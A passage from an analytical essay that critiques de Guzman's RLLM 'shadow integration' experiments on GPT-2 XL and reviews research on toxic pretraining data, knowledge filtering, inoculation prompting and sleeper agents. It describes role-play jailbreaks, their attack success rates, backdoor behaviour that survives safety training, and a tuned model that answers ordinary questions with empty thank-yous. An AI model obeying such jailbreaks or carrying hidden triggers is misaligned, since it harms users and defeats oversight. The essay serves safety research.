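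Tagging takes much less work than writing instructions, since a classifier can label millions of documents, although a language model could now write the instructions. The drawback is that a tag can also be used to call up the harmful material. A company can block the harmful tag on its own servers, but anyone who has the weights can still use it. Instructions might avoid this by tying the knowledge to a reason for restraint, but only if the model learns to follow them even when someone tells it not to. De Guzman didn't explain why it would.

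### Adding bad data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested an idea close to de Guzman's without mentioning Jung. They pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

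The researchers expected a rare concept to be hard to control because of how a network stores it. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They defined the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept: E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i, where v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with a useful concept, removing toxicity also damages that concept. In a tiny test network, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

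The models trained on 4chan text were more toxic at first but easier to clean up. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts from a benchmark called Toxigen:

| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 |
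| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering here means subtracting the toxic direction while the model generates text. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

This is good evidence for part of de Guzman's case. A model that has seen abuse represents it more clearly, but developers use that clearer representation to suppress abuse. Nobody taught these models why abuse is bad or showed them an AI mastering its worse side. The 4chan posts came with no instructions, and the best results came from subtracting the toxic direction.

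The jailbreak results are weaker. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using a program that searches for text that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model with 10% 4chan text, so exposure to abuse gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

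The study also tested two forms of tagging, one that added a toxicity score to each text and one that described it in words as toxic or non-toxic. On Toxigen, they reduced toxicity to 22.02 and 18.99. On a second benchmark, they reduced it only slightly, from the clean model's 31.15 to 28.32 and 30.09. Weak steering of the 4chan model resulted in lower toxicity than either form of tagging on both benchmarks.

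### Removing dangerous knowledge

The strongest evidence against step 3 comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, almost exactly the size de Guzman had asked for, on data from which they had removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to restore the harmless documents among those flagged in the last phase of training.

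They then tested the models on weapons-related biology, using questions chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

The researchers next attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing biology. The filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Removing the knowledge therefore protected against this kind of harm. This is the sound argument de Guzman had said was missing, though it applies to only one kind of data.

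However, the filtered models still used the relevant passage to answer when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker who finds the information elsewhere can therefore get the model to work with it. De Guzman's worry applies here, because a model that can't recognise the passage's purpose may be slow to refuse. A further technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material helped, but no defence withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

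Filtering works less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing a few bad examples could still bring out harmful answers. Earlier researchers had suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not of precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents.

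That distinction seems right, and it would improve de Guzman's argument. A model can learn to be rude from almost any novel, so removing the worst forums from the training data leaves plenty of rudeness and takes away the clearest examples of it. But a model can't work out a laboratory protocol from novels. De Guzman's remedy is therefore most plausible for deceit, cruelty and manipulation, which are what Jung was writing about, and least plausible for weapons.

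Real filters are also imperfect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic's models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so most of it remained. In July 2026 Anthropic described confining such knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off, which avoids the choice between keeping and deleting it. A trusted virologist could then use a model with this knowledge while the public used one without it.

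### Pairing harm with recognition

The LessWrong post on AI anti-patterns turns shadow integration into a design principle. It argues that safety training keeps a harmful pattern out of the model's behaviour without removing it from the model, and that training data should instead show the pattern being recognised and corrected. The post calls for first-person accounts by a mind that feels the pull of a destructive line of reasoning, such as protecting its own goals at all costs, and recognises it as a trap. It rejects horror stories about AI, which describe the danger from outside.

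De Guzman extends the jailbreak prediction to sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger makes them misbehave. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that this hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and de Guzman expects shadow integration to partly neutralise it.

De Guzman's main analogy is the training of T-cells, immune cells that attack threats. But this training, which happens in the thymus, exposes developing T-cells to the body's own proteins and eliminates the cells that react too strongly. The surviving cells learn what to leave alone without meeting any germs. This more closely resembles a model that trains only on harmless data and treats anything unfamiliar as suspect. Vaccination would be a better analogy because it presents a weakened threat in advance. De Guzman concedes that immune recognition can go wrong, as in autoimmune disease. The equivalent in a chatbot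 might be treating every ordinary request as a trap.

The post reports no experiments. The closest thing to a test of labelling harm during training is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. When training examples teach a useful skill along with a bad trait, the developer adds to each example an instruction that asks for the bad trait, trains the model, and then removes the instruction when people use the model.

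In a simple demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English and still often used capitals. It had learned to treat the Spanish as a response to the instruction.

They then used the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broader malice of models trained on three datasets, one of them insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An irrelevant instruction didn't work, and neither did one that resembled a working instruction but left out the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training pushes the model less to change its character as a whole. They think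 the security-class request in the earlier insecure-code experiment works the same way.

This gives de Guzman a better explanation than Jung does of why his stories might be safe to train on. A story that states outright that its AI has turned evil explains the AI's evil behaviour, so the model may not need to adopt that behaviour. But his stories aren't instructions, and he didn't compare them with versions that left out the explanation.

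Inoculation also works differently from integration. It keeps a bad trait from spreading into the model's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't teach the model to notice the trait or hold it back. Tan and colleagues found that several instructions could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which was not used in training and does not instruct the model to be malicious.

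## Experiments with shadow stories in GPT-2 XL

De Guzman tested shadow integration with RLLM, which fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on ten datasets, one after another. He suspects that the first two, which contain the shadow stories, account for much of the jailbreak resistance he measured.

### The ten stages

Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. If Y is the original GPT-2 XL, X1 to X10 are the datasets and C1 to C10 are the rounds of training, the final model is

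C10(C9(…C2(C1(Y, X1), X2)…, X9), X10).

The formula works from the inside out. C1 trains the original model on X1, C2 trains the result on X2, and so on. De Guzman calls these rounds of ordinary fine-tuning "compression". He uses "morphology" for the pattern that a dataset repeats. He adopted the term in *Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM)* (2023), having first named the method after "framework continuums".

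He describes the datasets for RLLMv3 in *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks*:

1. An AI named "AI" becomes evil.
2. The same AI learns to control its evil intentions and use them for good.
3. An AI malfunctions, turns to Jungian psychology and physics, and learns that chaos can also bring opportunities.
4. An AI with an ethical dilemma comes to understand the feminine side of its training data and integrates it.
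5. An AI does the same with the masculine side.
6. The AI acknowledges its shadow, its chaos and both of these sides, and integrates them all.
7. More stories follow on the same theme.
8. "Aligned AI" answers questions ethically and openly.
9. Aligned AI answers longer and more varied questions at greater length.
10. Aligned AI declines to answer weird, wrong or ambiguous questions.

The stories are very repetitive. In one published set about integration, every story has an AI search its own code, find the anima, the animus and the shadow, and struggle to reconcile them. The shadow in these stories consists of biases and fears and ends up as a reminder to stay vigilant, which is much milder than the malevolence of stage 1.

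De Guzman published the datasets, the code and the model from each stage, so other people could rerun the training. His list of settings gives three different values for weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, so they would first have to work out which one to use. Two of the values probably come from RLLMv1, an earlier run with 24 datasets.

The same procedure can produce very different characters. With only three datasets, RLLMv2 turned GPT-2 XL and two other small models into paperclip maximisers, which put making paperclips above everything else. In a comment on *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* (2025), de Guzman mentions versions that fear ice cream or act as a "quasi-deity". Training on a few sets of stories can evidently give GPT-2 XL a strong persona without any lesson about the shadow, so the shadow stories would have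 to add something beyond a strong persona.

### How well RLLMv3 resisted

De Guzman tested RLLMv3 on three popular jailbreaks, prompts in which the model has to play an AI without moral limits and then answer whether it will kill humans. He ran each one 500 times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's word choice somewhat random. He counted 344, 335 and 338 attempts as resisted, or 67.8% overall. When he replaced the question in the third jailbreak with an open-ended request for something offensive, the share he counted as resisted fell to 33.4%.

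The three jailbreaks ended in the same question, and RLLMv3 gave an acceptable answer 96.6% of the time when de Guzman asked that question plainly. Commentary published on his site in 2026 treats the three similar rates as a sign of a general defence, but the model may simply have learned a good answer to that question. That would explain why the rate halved when he asked for something else, and why the defence also weakened when he shortened or lengthened the question. De Guzman suspected that the changes made it harder for the network to find an ethical response.

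The 1,500 attempts also repeat only three prompts, so they give a precise estimate of how RLLMv3 responds to those prompts but little evidence of how it would respond to others.

The commentary also claims that RLLM beat RLHF on this kind of attack, since the first jailbreak worked on much larger models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini-Pro. De Guzman gave no defence rates for those models, so the comparison is between a percentage for RLLM and some examples for RLHF. A model also needs some skill to follow a jailbreak's instructions. The first jailbreak asks for two answers in two voices, but RLLMv3's most probable response was a single refusal in its own voice. That is a good response, but a model too weak to follow the instructions could easily give it too.

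De Guzman scored the responses himself. He read more than 3,000 of them, which made him physically sick. He doesn't say what counted as resisting or mention a second rater, and two careful readers could easily score some responses differently. For example, at almost zero temperature, where the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, RLLMv3 responded to the reworded jailbreak by imagining a world in which every word is offensive, then promised a society where everyone can communicate safely and respectfully.

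RLLMv3's answers to ordinary questions are a bigger problem. *Can RLLMv3′s ability to defend against jailbreaks be attributed to datasets* (2024) lists the model's responses to 35 prompts, three of which contain strings of random characters. For 17 of the 32 real questions, including ones about the Rwandan genocide, the Great Depression and antibiotic resistance, the whole answer was "Thank you for your question. Glad to be of service." Most of the other answers begin "As Aligned AI" and contain little information. In a separate set of examples, de Guzman asked the model whether it would drink water, and it offered to discuss the ethical considerations.

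A model that says this little will rarely say anything harmful. If de Guzman counted a bare thank-you as resisting a jailbreak, some of the 67.8% comes from such replies. He also reported that RLLMv3 got through the 35 prompts 2.86 times faster than the original model and counted this as an improvement. But fine-tuning doesn't change how much computation each word takes, so the speedup probably came from shorter answers.

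Some evidence suggests that the tuned model can do more than thank people. De Guzman gave it a puzzle in which Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and asked it to complete a sentence about what she believes is inside. RLLMv3 answered "popcorn" in 72 of 100 runs, compared with 55 of 200 for the original GPT-2 XL. This is only one puzzle, though, and he had no broad measure of what the model still knew. Someone had suggested MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but running it on his laptop would have taken about 58 days.

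### Moving the shadow stories

De Guzman then trained two variations. RLLMv7 uses the same datasets but moves the two shadow stages later, and RLLMv10 keeps the original order but adds more stories to stage 1. These are the shares of attempts he counted as resisted:

| Prompt | RLLMv3 | RLLMv7 | RLLMv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about killing humans | 96.6% | 195 of 200 (97.5%) | Not reported |
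| First jailbreak | 344 of 500 (68.8%) | 104 of 200 (52.0%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
| Reworded jailbreak | 33.4% | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

He expected RLLMv7 to do better than RLLMv3 because its shadow stories came closer to the end of training. It did worse on both jailbreaks, and he acknowledged that this contradicted his hypothesis. The two models gave similar answers to the 35 ordinary prompts, and he correctly concluded that jailbreaks can reveal differences that ordinary questions don't.

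The difference on the first jailbreak is too large to come from the randomness of the responses. The two models together resisted 448 of 700 attempts, or 64%. If both had the same true defence rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.64 × 0.36 × (1/500 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.040.

The observed difference is 0.688 − 0.520 = 0.168, so z = 0.168 / 0.040 ≈ 4.2. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

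Biased scoring is also unlikely to explain the difference. To create the whole difference, de Guzman would have had to wrongly mark about 34 of RLLMv7's 200 responses as failures, and he was hoping for the opposite result.

But he trained each version only once, so the test shows that these two models differ, not that the order of the stages caused the difference. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of the stories within a stage, and a second RLLMv3 trained with different choices would come out somewhat different. Testing the same two models many times can't show whether the difference came from the order of the stages or from these other choices.

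Even if the order of the stages did matter, it would be hard to tell which change made the difference. De Guzman's uploads to the model-sharing site Hugging Face confirm that the shadow stories were stage 4 of RLLMv7 (*GPT2XL_RLLMv7-4*) and that the stories about controlling the shadow were stage 5 (*shadow_integration.text*). In RLLMv3, stage 5 held the masculine stories (*RLLMv3.2-5*), so moving the shadow stages moved other stages too. RLLMv7 might have done worse because its training began with different stories, whatever those stories were about.

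It is also possible that the shadow stories do harm that the later stages partly undo. When a developer fine-tunes a network on one dataset after another, the later training tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier. RLLMv3 had nine stages after the stories of the AI turning evil, and RLLMv7 had six. On this explanation, RLLMv3 did better because the additional training overwrote more of what it learned from those stories. The RLLMv7 result fits this explanation as well as de Guzman's, which is that the early shadow stories gave RLLMv3 a better foundation.

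A run without the shadow stages would help to separate these explanations, but all three runs included them. Removing stages 1 and 2 wouldn't remove the idea entirely, because an AI also acknowledges its shadow in stages 6 and 7.

Another of his runs suggests that the defence against jailbreaks doesn't depend only on the first two stages. The Hugging Face page *RLLMv3.2 3* lists a variant called RLLMv3-7.1, noting that he "swapped truth dataset to Q&A" and that it "failed at jailbreaks though". He gives no defence rate for this variant. *RLLMv3.2-7* lists a file called "truth" at stage 7 of RLLMv3, although his post describes that stage as more stories of integration. If the file was about truth, a change unrelated to the shadow seems to have made the defence fail, but if it was about integration, the later shadow material matters as well.

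### More stories about an evil AI

For RLLMv10, de Guzman added 167 stories to the 500 in stage 1 and left the other nine stages as they were. Resistance to the first jailbreak barely changed, but resistance to the reworded one rose by 24 points. He suggested that the extra stories had narrowed the range of offensive responses without affecting much else. The model answered the popcorn puzzle correctly in 147 of 200 runs, about the same rate as before, which supports his suggestion that little else changed.

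This result is a problem for the claim that integration protects the model. The new stories were about an AI turning evil, and he added none about how it regains control. If the model were protected by learning control, adding only stories about turning evil should have helped little or even hurt. The result is also a problem for the simplest version of the Waluigi effect, which implies that more stories about an evil AI would make the evil character easier to bring out.

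De Guzman could reasonably reply that stage 2 still came afterwards and had more material to integrate. But this makes the theory very flexible, because it would also fit a fall in resistance, which he would then have attributed to too much shadow and not enough integration. He actually concluded that future runs might need more integration stories, even though this gain came without them.

The change may also have little to do with the content of the stories. On the reworded jailbreak, the three models resisted 33.4%, 14.5% and 57.5% of attempts, after fairly modest changes to the training. The rate might also change a lot if de Guzman repeated the same training with a different random seed. His list of models on Hugging Face, *GPT2XL_RLLMv1*, includes runs numbered up to RLLMv20 and three versions of RLLMv10 that seem to differ only in weight decay, so he may already have the models he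 needs to measure how unstable the rate is.

RLLMv10 does support his more modest claim that a model can be trained on a good deal of harmful text without losing its resistance. Increasing the number of stories about an evil AI by a third didn't noticeably weaken the model's defence against either jailbreak.

### The Synthetic State Hypothesis

De Guzman wrote in a February 2024 post that he did not know why RLLM made GPT-2 XL resistant. A year later, in *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses*, he said the reasons were still not "fully understood" and offered three possibilities. The stages might create safeguards that depend on one another, they might mimic human moral development, or training every weight might leave no back door for an attacker. He had already defended the third idea in the argument about where a Waluigi sits in the network.

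A commenter on that post called it "way overhyped". The commenter had no objection to fine-tuning, but wrote that it doesn't address the open problems in teaching a machine human values, such as what it should do when people disagree. De Guzman agreed that the post was full of hype and admitted he wasn't certain his method worked. He described RLLM as an attempt to sequentially model worlds in which evolution had favoured a particular ethic.

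The commentary on his site is much more confident. Its index, *Research*, calls RLLMv7 "the causal experiment" and concludes that alignment is "a foundation, not a feature". The commentary bases the Synthetic State Hypothesis on this result. The hypothesis is that a model given enough samples of experience in an environment acquires a "synthetic state", a lasting disposition that guides its responses. The order of the experiences is supposed to determine the quality of the state, much as a child who learns empathy early sees later events through it.

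The index contains no new comparison of stage orders to justify the stronger claim. Order often matters in ordinary fine-tuning, because each dataset changes the weights that the next one starts from. The commentary's claim that order wouldn't matter if RLLM were just fine-tuning on suitable text is therefore wrong, and even a well-replicated effect of order wouldn't show that the model had developed morally.

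The commentary also states that meeting the shadow before integrating it gives a different result from the reverse order. None of the three runs tested this, because the AI turns evil before it learns control in RLLMv3, RLLMv7 and RLLMv10.

The other evidence offered for a deeper difference is the wording of two refusals. At almost zero temperature, both models responded to the first jailbreak by refusing to help kill someone. RLLMv7's answer was that helping would violate its "ethical code", while RLLMv3's was that it would violate its "ethical alignment" and have "severe consequences". De Guzman thought RLLMv3 gave the stronger argument because it considered the consequences. The commentary presents this as the difference between internalised ethics and mere rule-following. A few words are weak evidence for that conclusion, and a person who mentions severe consequences may only be afraid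 of punishment.

Testing the hypothesis also requires a way to detect a synthetic state other than counting resisted jailbreaks. The commentary takes the three rates near 68% as evidence that RLLMv3 has such a state, and the 33.4% rate as evidence that the state has boundaries. If high and low rates both count as support, the hypothesis adds nothing to the observation that training changed the model's behaviour. The commentary concedes that these states might be just sophisticated pattern matching, and that nobody has shown that the method works in models larger than GPT-2 XL.

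De Guzman's later material mostly repackages the 2024 results. The description of *Deepdive Podcast*, an episode reassessing RLLMv10, calls RLLM a form of "Morphological Reinforcement Learning", which trains models in layered artificial worlds. No one outside his project appears to have repeated the RLLM runs.
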